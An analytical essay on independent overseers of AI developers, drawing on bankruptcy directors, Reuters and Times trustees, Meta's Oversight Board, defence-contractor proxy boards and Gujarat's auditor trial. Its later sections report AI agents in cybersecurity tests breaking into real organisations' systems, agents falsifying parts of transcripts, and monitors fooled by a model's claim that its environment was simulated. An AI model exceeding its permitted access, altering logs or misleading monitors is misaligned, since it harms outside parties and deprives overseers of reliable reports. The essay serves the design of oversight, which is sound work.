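Many companies now prepare for bankruptcy by adding a restructuring expert to the board. The board then hands this person decisions on which the other directors have a conflict of interest, such as whether to sue the company's owners. *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel, 2022) is the first empirical study of these "bankruptcy directors", who have no job at the company and often no earlier ties to it. However, the shareholders usually choose them, on the advice of the company's lawyers, even when those same shareholders are to be investigated.

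The study began with 770 companies that had more than $250 million in assets or liabilities and filed for Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019. For 454 of them, court papers listed the directors and included the disclosure statement that creditors read before voting on a plan. A search of these statements for claims that a director was independent or disinterested found 78 cases with a bankruptcy director. The share of companies making such a claim rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019.

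They then compared the share of their claims that unsecured creditors could expect to recover at the 193 or 194 companies with enough financial data. After adjusting for debt, ownership, industry and year, they found that expected recoveries were about 20 percentage points lower at companies with a bankruptcy director.

The simple averages were much closer, at 28% with a bankruptcy director and 37% without, and that difference could be due to chance. Ellias and colleagues suggest that differences between the companies hid the true gap until the regression adjusted for them. But their regression without any adjustments already shows a gap of 19 points. Most of the change therefore seems to come from studying fewer companies, which makes the size of the gap less certain.

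The main dispute is whether the directors caused the lower recoveries. Companies may appoint them because they expect an unusually difficult bankruptcy, with quarrelling creditors or trouble with regulators, and the study could not measure these difficulties. It acknowledges this and claims only that the burden of proof now lies with the directors' defenders. In the study's data, recoveries were no lower when a bankruptcy director had investigated insiders than when one had done other work. This makes it less likely that lenient investigations explain the gap, though companies may not report every investigation.

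The evidence on incentives is stronger. Ellias and colleagues identified 15 people who took such seats repeatedly and had held 252 independent directorships between them. Two law firms represented the company in 47% of the bankruptcies that the researchers could match to one of these people. A director who wants the next appointment has a reason not to upset the law firms and private equity owners who arrange it. Ellias and colleagues call this "auditioning bias".

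For example, the private equity owners of the retailer Neiman Marcus had moved its online business, MyTheresa, out of creditors' reach, and they appointed two bankruptcy directors to deal with the resulting claims. Each received $250,000 plus $500 an hour. When one of them testified about the investigation, the judge called him "unprepared, uneducated, and borderline incompetent", and he resigned weeks later. The other settled the claims for a package worth about $172 million, although the creditors' committee valued the transferred assets at about $1 billion. The committee accepted because the company needed to reorganise quickly. Four months after the bankruptcy ended, the owners listed MyTheresa at a valuation of $2.2 billion. However, the settlement may have looked more reasonable at the time, because an attempt to sell MyTheresa a year earlier had attracted no offer above $500 million.

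Defenders of bankruptcy directors reply that ordinary directors rarely understand restructuring and that an expert can settle disputes that would otherwise drain the company's resources. The study found no sign that cases with bankruptcy directors were shorter or drew fewer objections, though it acknowledges that it may have measured the wrong things.

"The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors" proposes that judges treat a bankruptcy director as neutral only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors whose claims are at risk support the appointment. Miller objects that early in a case nobody knows exactly who those creditors are. He would make the company disclose the director's connections and prove that the selection and the process were fair. Ellis and Yeh doubt that creditors are neutral either, since a creditors' committee that litigates at the estate's expense has little reason to limit its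 spending.

The study is a reason to ask who recommended an AI developer's independent director and who could offer that person the next seat. Few people are qualified for these seats, as in bankruptcy, and a reputation for being difficult could end a director's career. A developer could give outsiders a say in the choice by letting an attorney general or regulator reject candidates for its safety committee.

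### Fitting the devices to an AI developer

| Device in insolvency | Closest equivalent for AI | Possible trigger | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers stay and file reports | Risk and incident reports to a state | Developer's size, as in existing laws | Managers write the reports |
| Court permission for unusual transactions | Approval before a major release | A planned release above a set capability | No specialised court exists |
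| Examiner | Investigator whom a court appoints and who must publish | A serious incident or a dangerous capability | May report too late |
| UK monitor | Embedded supervisor with consent rights | The same, while the danger lasts | A forbidden release may be impossible to undo |
| Bankruptcy trustee | Temporary replacement of the developer's managers | Fraud, or defiance of an order to stop | Hardly anyone is both qualified and independent |

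The $5 million rule for examiners is useful because nobody has to prove wrongdoing. Large debts are enough, because they mean that many people could lose money. For AI, the trigger could be a dangerous capability, with an examiner appointed automatically on request once a model reached something like OpenAI's Critical threshold. But creditors know what a company owes them, while only the developer's staff and a few evaluators know how a new model performed in testing. A developer that wanted to avoid an examiner could test less thoroughly. The trigger would therefore have to include facts that outsiders can check, such as the computing power used in training or an attack on another company.

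Insolvent companies also usually start the process themselves, because a filing protects them from their creditors. AI developers would gain nothing similar by asking for an examiner. A legislature could impose one or offer developers an incentive to accept one, such as limited protection from certain lawsuits while the examiner was in place. Such protection would be hard to justify to the people harmed, so requiring an examiner seems better for the most dangerous models.

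Finding someone to stand in for the creditors is harder. Creditors have lost known amounts of money, and they have lawyers and a vote on the company's plan. The people whom an AI model might harm don't know who they are, and some may not have been born. At FTX even the creditors' committee opposed a public investigation, since its cost would come out of what creditors recovered. The US Trustee, who had lost nothing, requested the investigation and argued that the findings would matter to the whole cryptocurrency industry. A public official with a similar right to demand an examiner at an AI developer would probably represent the public better than a committee of the developer's customers or investors.

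An AI developer could itself go bankrupt, and insolvency law would then work against safety in some respects. Whoever ran the company would have to seek the best return for creditors, and its most valuable asset might be the weights of a dangerous model. Bankruptcy law also allows a company to stop performing burdensome contracts, perhaps including one that gave a safety committee a right of approval. Anyone drafting such a contract should find out whether the right would survive bankruptcy.

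The comparison with insolvency law is weakest where harm cannot be undone. A late investigation can be acceptable in insolvency because much of what goes wrong is reversible. A court can order shareholders to return money they should not have received, and a creditor who is eventually repaid in full with interest has lost little. No court order can reverse the release of a dangerous model's weights, so an examiner's report could at best help prevent the next release.

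For irreversible harm, the most useful part of bankruptcy law is the automatic stay, which halts most claims against a company as soon as it files for bankruptcy. The stay keeps things as they are while a judge learns the facts, and the judge can lift it for a creditor who shows good reason. A similar rule for AI would suspend a release as soon as a defined event occurred and require the developer to justify going ahead. Like the emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, a suspension would need a short time limit and a quick hearing. Bankruptcy judges often hear urgent requests within days of a filing. A judge could hear a case about an AI release as quickly, but would need an expert independent of the developer to explain the evidence.

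## How independent directors and trustees have fared in other companies

An overseer can pass every legal test of independence and still be easy to control. For example, General Growth replaced many of its independent managers shortly before the vote they had been appointed to cast.

How an overseer is appointed, paid and removed is therefore a better guide to how it will behave in a dispute. Outside backing matters too. Unless someone else is ready to step in, a company may ignore its overseer or rewrite the rules, as the owner of Ben & Jerry's did with the bylaws.

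### The Reuters founders' share

In 1984 the news agency Reuters faced much the same problem as Anthropic did before its listing. The agency's owners wanted to sell shares to the public but also to protect principles from 1941, which commit it to independence, integrity and freedom from bias. According to Thomson Reuters, the owners created a separate company to hold a "Founders Share". That company's directors, known as trustees, could limit any shareholder to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution.

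The trustees' best-known decision was to make an exception to the limit when the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, which let the Thomson family's holding company own more than half of the combined business. They may have been right, since the buyer accepted the principles and the trustees kept their role. But their decision shows that a veto can become a bargaining tool when the company needs a deal. The share may also have discouraged buyers who wanted to influence the news, though there would be little evidence of bids that were never made.

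The trustees are fairly secure. A nomination committee proposes new trustees, and the existing board appoints them and chooses its own chair, most recently Stephen Toope (Thomson Reuters, 2026). This keeps management from picking its own overseers, but it also means the trustees answer to very few people, which is Fried and Reiter's complaint about guardians.

Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* says that 14 to 18 trustees meet at least twice a year. They receive reports, meet senior managers, and can speak to the company's board and the editor-in-chief when necessary. This arrangement is fast enough to deal with a change of ownership, which takes months, but would be far too slow for a dispute over one news story or one AI model.

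The trustees also have an easier task than Anthropic's trustees. The principles include commercial success, since they require the company to spare no effort to develop its business and keep its leading position. A reputation for unbiased news also helps to sell news. Holding back a profitable AI model can create a much sharper conflict between mission and profit.

### The independent directors of The Times

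Rupert Murdoch already owned two British newspapers, The Sun and the News of the World, when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The government attached conditions to the purchase to keep his new papers separate and their editors independent. Six "independent national directors" on the board of the papers' holding company helped enforce these conditions.

Under the terms published by the UK government, the owner could not appoint or dismiss either editor without the approval of a majority of the six directors. A majority also had to agree before anyone could join or leave the group, so the owner could not avoid a veto by replacing directors.

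The independent directors used their veto after James Harding left as editor of The Times in December 2012. Harding had resigned when he learned that the owner wanted someone else, so the directors' power over dismissals did not protect him. The company chose John Witherow, the editor of The Sunday Times, to replace him, and promoted Witherow's deputy, Martin Ivens. The directors refused to approve either man, apparently because they suspected a plan to merge the two papers, Press Gazette reported.

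Both men worked as "acting" editors during the nine-month stand-off, and the directors then confirmed them. In the statement InPublishing printed, the directors said they would commission independent audits, when necessary, of any plan that might affect the papers' separate characters. Staff could also bring them concerns through the company's whistle-blowing service. The veto drew attention to the threat of a merger, and the titles stayed separate, but the owner had both of its chosen editors in place from the first day.

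An AI developer could get around a badly worded veto in the same way. If a committee can block the "release" of a model, managers might offer it to selected customers as a "preview" while the committee deliberates. The veto would have to cover temporary and limited releases too.

The government let the directors' powers end. In 2019 it replaced the 1981 conditions with new undertakings, after the culture ministry noted that the old arrangements did not make clear who was responsible for what (DCMS, 2019). Under the new undertakings, the company still needed the consent of a majority of the directors to sell either title. On 1 February 2021 the owner asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether, according to the UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022).

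The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, agreed in February 2022. Press Gazette reported that she thought the news industry had changed and that the effect on the range of voices in the media would probably be small. Both editors supported the change because the company had promised to write editorial independence into their contracts. In a letter published by the UK government, the independent directors agreed that contracts were the best protection. The company proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor and mediate disputes, a much weaker role than approving appointments.

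The directors' and editors' support suggests that the owner was not merely escaping its promises, although the editors worked for the company making the request. Still, a contract mainly helps an editor who is willing to challenge an employer, and Harding had left without doing so. For OpenAI, the case is a warning that outside backing lasts only as long as the outsider stays interested. The attorneys general can prevent the company from weakening its safety committee on its own, but a later attorney general might agree to let it do so.

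### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its members are outside experts, not directors of Meta. They rule on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta must carry out their rulings. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* explains that Meta must respond to these recommendations within 60 days but can reject them.

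The board has used its powers often. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta adopted in whole or in part. Both authors sit on the board, and the 75% is the board's own figure. It is weak evidence of how much Meta gave up, because a company can accept many easy suggestions and reject a few difficult ones.

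In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the US and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. These changes affected far more posts than Meta's Oversight Board could review. The board could not block them, and in April it could only criticise Meta for acting "hastily". It had a veto over individual cases, but management controlled the rules those cases depended on. A committee that could stop individual AI models but had no say in the thresholds for testing them would have a similar problem.

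Money has been the board's other weakness. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has already given. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. But in April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the budget significantly, planned more cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Tech Brew (2026) added that Meta and the board were discussing a full split, after which the board would serve other platforms and look for its own funding.

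In May 2026 Meta agreed to give its oversight board another $13 million, which the board says will secure its work through 2028 (CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*). Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had not yet transferred all the money for 2028 while talks about the board's future continued.

There is no good evidence that Meta cut the budget to punish the board. Platformer attributes the cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressure. But members negotiating for their institution's survival have a reason to avoid a fight with Meta even if nobody threatens them. An irrevocable trust protects an overseer from this pressure only if it holds enough money to fund the overseer through a long dispute.

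The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter that recommends the board's experience to AI companies. In it, Yoshino and Lemos propose bodies with irrevocable funding, members from around the world, and fixed, staggered terms that a company can cut short only for cause. These bodies would publish their reasons, and the company would have to respond in public. They find that Anthropic's trust falls short of this standard, partly because of its secrecy and its trustees' short terms. The board may be looking for new clients, so its members have an interest in this advice. Most of it is sensible, but the members' own experience suggests that the level of funding should also be guaranteed.

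### Directors approved by the US government

Some American defence contractors have foreign owners. To keep those owners from seeing its secrets, the US government requires the companies to put people it has approved on their boards. This arrangement is probably the closest existing model for a publicly backed overseer inside an AI developer.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the system. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get the security clearance it needs for classified work until it agrees to suitable safeguards. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes several kinds. If a foreign shareholder owns 10% of the shares and has no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. A contractor controlled by a foreign company needs one of two much stricter arrangements.

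Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps its rights as a shareholder and appoints one or two directors. The board also has three outside directors, who must be American citizens with security clearances and must outnumber the owner's appointees. The outside directors and the cleared executives on the board form a Government Security Committee, which oversees classified and export-controlled work. The owner can take part in business decisions but can't see classified information without authorisation.

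A proxy agreement takes almost all control away from the owner. Three approved Americans become directors and vote the owner's shares as they see fit. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the company, pledge its stock, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust works nearly the same way, except that the owner also gives the trustees legal title to the shares.

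DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires these directors and proxy holders to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but consistently with US national security concerns. The compliance firm ISI attributes their friction with the rest of the board to these two obligations. If a contract with an overseas affiliate would raise profits but harm security, the outside directors must refuse it.

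The arrangement does well on appointment, removal and outside backing. The agency must approve each outside director or proxy holder, so a company can't install more convenient people on its own, as General Growth did. Proxy holders must have had no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or its foreign owner. The government also has a strong sanction, because a contractor that loses its clearance loses its classified business. The weak point is pay, which the company normally provides.

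According to ISI, the contractor's security officer is the committee's main adviser and works under its authority, and the committee's chair must agree to the officer's appointment. OpenAI's safety committee could use a similar officer. DCSA reviews each contractor's compliance every year, and the agreements expire after five years, which gives the government a regular chance to demand changes.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) put the number of facilities under some form of these safeguards at more than 600. Companies will evidently accept government-approved directors if they want the contracts badly enough. It is much harder to tell how well the directors perform, because the agency publishes their duties in detail but not how often they overrule an owner or how many leaks they prevent.

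A government could adapt this arrangement by licensing the most capable AI models only to developers with approved safety directors. Those directors would have a harder job than the ones at defence contractors, who apply fairly clear rules on who may see which information. No comparably clear rules determine whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Governments might also be less reliable in approving safety directors. A government clearly wants to keep military secrets from foreigners, but it might want a powerful AI model for its own use and approve directors who would rush it.

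### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of these cases isolates the effect of an overseer's independence, because the companies differed in many other ways. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. In the trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories hired their environmental auditors.

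From 1996, a court required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, but it barely looked at the reports because it didn't believe them.

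The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
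| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to take the same readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported a figure just below the legal limit when the true one was above it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but ordinary audits caught only 7%.

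The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Attracting more honest people could explain only part of this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The size of this reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the reduction. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real.

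The plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that had been furthest over the limit. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit slightly, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from accurate reports. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, and the increase could be due to chance.

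Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With central payment alone, plants could keep shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors could accept higher pay without doing better work if nobody re-checked their results.

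The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the result obvious and the comparison unfair, since nobody should have expected honest reports from auditors whom the factories hired. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. This is a fair criticism of the trial's novelty but a much weaker one of its usefulness, because Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its own auditor. Even if the point was obvious, few regulators had acted on it.

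Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors. 3ie, which funded the trial, attributes the adoption to unusual local conditions, including court pressure and agreement on all sides that the old system had failed. India's national audit rules of 2025 also call for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors will still be lenient unless their fees come from a common pool.

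### Who should appoint and pay an AI developer's overseers

The evidence from Gujarat is a good reason not to let developers choose their own evaluators, and to be cautious about reforms that change only how evaluators are paid. METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whether to invite it. An outside body could assign evaluators instead, pay them from a pooled fund like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and ask a second team to repeat some of their work.

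Random assignment would be difficult with so few developers and so few capable evaluators. An auditor who has learned to sample waste water can do it at any factory, but an evaluator may need months to understand how one company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor has to learn a client's business. For AI, that might mean two or three years with one developer, though a stay that long would give the evaluator more time to grow sympathetic to its managers.

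Re-checks would be even harder to copy. A second engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model or confirm that a monitoring system was switched on, and assigned teams should do so. But two honest experts can see the same test results and disagree about whether the model is dangerous, so paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to guess that team's answer.

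The trial also tested only people who report, not people who can block a decision. Someone with a veto needs protection from removal as well as from commercial pressure, and the defence contractors are a better model for that. The company could nominate safety directors who understand the technology, and a public authority could approve them and any replacements. Their pay could come from a fund large enough to last their whole term, though no experiment has tested this combination.

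Better appointments will not achieve much unless companies are penalized for ignoring what the overseers find. Gujarat's regulator could shut factories, but only the plants most likely to be shut cut their pollution. California's fines for frontier developers are probably too small to have a similar effect.

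## Who learns what inside and outside the company

The engineers who checked Gujarat's auditors could measure the smoke from a chimney themselves. Few overseers of an AI developer can check the company's claims as directly. They mostly read documents that its staff have written or selected. This weakens the main argument for internal overseers, that people inside the company know more than a regulator can.

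Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets stockholders inspect certain records and gives directors a much wider right to examine the company's books for any purpose reasonably related to their role. But even a director who is entitled to see every test result learns from one only if they know the test took place, ask for the result and understand it.

### What each overseer can demand

| Overseer | What it can demand | Who prepares what it reads | Main gap |
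| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's mission trustees | Information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose | The company | The company can refuse on grounds such as customers' confidentiality |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Through its chair, what the company's directors regularly receive and anything else they learn about safety | Company staff | Managers may not have told the directors |
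| METR's evaluators inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Often nobody, because the evaluators can look for themselves | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| An American state regulator | The filings listed in the statute | The company | No right to examine a model before release |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents, and access to a model to evaluate it | The company, and experts the Commission appoints | It has to know what to ask for |
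| A court | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | The company searches its files, and the lawyers choose what to present | Somebody has to sue first |

Only the embedded evaluators can browse. Everyone else has to ask for something in particular or wait for the company to offer it.

A reviewer who depends on the company's documents can still provide some oversight. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, written answers, interviews with key employees, and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The critique was probably the most useful document, because the team knew the company's systems and had set out to find weaknesses in the report's argument. A board committee could ask for a similar critique before every major release.

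In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, on the danger of models automating AI research. It then published an updated review that reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside reviewers can therefore improve a company's reasoning, but they are less likely to discover a fact that the company left out or didn't know.

### What OpenAI's directors were not told

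Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, said in a 2024 podcast that she and her fellow directors had learned of the release on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. The board therefore could not discuss ChatGPT before its release or judge whether Altman had a conflict of interest.

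Toner repeated the claim about ChatGPT in a video deposition that jurors saw in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Toner had helped dismiss Altman in 2023 and had reasons to defend that decision. But their accounts of the release agree, and Toner had given hers two years before the trial.

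OpenAI's managers have a reasonable defence. The Atlantic reported that they had presented ChatGPT internally as a low-key research preview, and that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Boards aren't expected to approve every preview. But if managers failed to foresee how much this product would matter, a board that hears only what managers consider important will sometimes miss the most important developments.

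Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed releases, when only one had. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed". A false assurance is more troubling than silence because it gives directors a reason not to ask questions. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a board that believed the assurance would have done nothing legally wrong. Anyone with access to the safety board's records could have checked the claim quickly.

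Altman disputes that he deceived the board. Under cross-examination he would not concede that it had dismissed him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived people: Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Altman said he was unaware of their testimony but disagreed with it.

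WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found that the old directors had acted abruptly and had not given him a chance to respond to their concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. The directors might have learned something they didn't know if they had heard his response.

The jury decided the case on timing, so its verdict didn't settle who was telling the truth. That question matters less for the design of oversight than it did for Altman's reputation. Whether he misled the directors or merely communicated badly, they had full legal control of OpenAI and still didn't know what it was releasing.

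### What outside directors know at other companies

OpenAI's old board could have been an exception. Two studies of ordinary companies suggest that outside directors can learn a lot, but how much they learn depends on the company and on the work they do there.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines what happened when new American rules in the early 2000s forced some companies to add outside directors. It is normally hard to tell whether outside directors improve a company or successful companies choose more of them. Because the change came from the rules, the researchers could compare companies that had to add outsiders with companies that already complied. They also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company, rating it harder if few stock analysts followed the company, or if the analysts' forecasts disagreed widely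 or turned out wrong.

Adding outside directors improved performance where information about the company was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. A frontier developer surely belongs in the second group, since even its own researchers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. But the study measured profits and market value, not safety, so a director who lowered profits by delaying a dangerous model would count as a failure. The study is best read as a warning that independent directors may make poor decisions if nobody makes it easier to inform them.

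*What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) compared the returns that independent directors and executives earned when they bought shares in their own company. If the independent directors knew little about the company, they should have earned less than the executives. They beat the market by a substantial margin and did only slightly worse than the executives over most periods. Members of the audit committee, which supervises the accounts, earned more than other independent directors at the same company.

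This is good evidence that directors know more than critics often assume, but weaker evidence that they would know about a dangerous model. Directors can learn at an ordinary board meeting that sales are strong, whereas only a few engineers, or nobody, may know about a flaw in the monitoring of AI agents. The result for audit committees suggests that directors learn from regular work on one subject, which is encouraging for OpenAI's safety committee. However, the gap between executives and independent directors was wider at companies with weak governance, which suggests that independent directors are least informed relative to executives where executives face the fewest checks.

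### Anthropic's search of its own records

Sometimes even a company's managers don't know about an incident. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model did have access and broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, had known about the connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

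Anthropic's trustees could have used all their information rights without learning about this, because the evidence was in transcripts that the company had stored but not properly reviewed. A regulator reading Anthropic's filings would not have learned about it either, nor would a court, unless someone had known enough to sue.

Once Anthropic started looking, it could investigate in ways no outsider could match. It could search all its transcripts, rerun the models from chosen points with altered evidence, analyse their internal activity and examine their training data. Its first search still missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this while assembling files for METR, and those files contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents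 again and no others as serious.

One weakness of having Claude check Claude is that the checker may accept the model's false claims. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, the monitors missed the most worrying of the three original incidents because they accepted the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated. The wider search did catch that incident, so the two methods are not equally reliable. But neither provides as much assurance as a person carefully reading every transcript, which is impossible with 481 million of them.

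Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. A director who had read only the July report would have known most of what happened but misunderstood why, and might have approved better network settings and left the model's training alone.

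In another case, Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety filters had not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting responsible also turned off the logging of suspicious messages, so finding them later meant going back to the raw transcripts. An overseer who checked the log would have seen nothing wrong.

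### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had far less access to OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack than Anthropic had to its own.

| | Anthropic's search of its own records | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records | 141,006 test runs, later about 481 million transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
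| Who selected them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which added more after METR pointed out gaps |
| Running the models involved | Yes | Only one of the two, and not the main one |
| Staff | Its own employees | Nine researchers, interviewed in some depth |
| Causes in training | Examined, with no single cause found | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control over publication | Anthropic | METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |

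The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the limits of this set, and OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board.

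Other overseers could copy this check. A director or regulator who receives selected records can compare them with a source that whoever chose them did not compile, such as a network log or a list of completed tests.

The scope was a bigger limitation than the data. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its investigation. The investigators could establish in detail what the agents had done, but not whether managers had handled the danger competently. A safety committee would need to know that before deciding whether to trust those managers with the next model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its researchers could not use it either.

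Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material for the investigators, and Sol also made up about 5% of the AI agents in the attack. The investigators found no specific case of Sol lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have detected one. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

METR also admits that it needs companies to invite it back. It worried that a harsh report would discourage them from admitting investigators after future incidents, and this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. In its Frontier Risk Report earlier in 2026, METR acknowledged that its relationships with companies had influenced which redactions it contested, and that it had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers of a report by invited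 evaluators should expect some criticism to be missing.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching training data for similar behaviour. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents comes closer to these requirements. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees who are free to share confidential information.

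These cases only partly support the claim that insiders know more. Employees with access to the systems know the most, and trustees and independent directors are not among them. Preparing files for an outsider also led Anthropic's employees to discover something they had missed.

### Staff and direct access

The simplest remedy is to give an internal overseer its own technical staff, who could read test results before managers summarise them, repeat a sample of the tests, and tell directors which questions to ask. Two or three engineers reporting to OpenAI's safety committee would cost the company almost nothing compared with training a model. They would also need job security, because engineers who hope to be promoted by the managers they review have a reason to be lenient.

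Such staff need direct access to records, because without it they will spend their time asking for documents they can't identify. Read-only access to test results, incident logs and the minutes of internal safety reviews would have let them check, without anyone's permission, the assurance McCauley described. The volume of records makes this difficult. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs warns in Global Security Mag that auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and can't vouch for the rest. He wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

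The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would make the search easier. They would cover releases as well as early choices, such as which incidents staff had classed as minor. A supervisor would read each record in full, and the public would see a summary. The records would show what the company had decided and who had objected. They would not have revealed the open internet connection at Anthropic, because nobody had decided to leave it open.

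Direct access is also less useful if the records are inaccurate. METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined. The falsifications it found were small and obvious, but more capable agents might hide theirs better. METR has since argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most sensitive security systems. An overseer could ask for copies of the logs to be kept on a system that neither the agents nor the team running them could alter.

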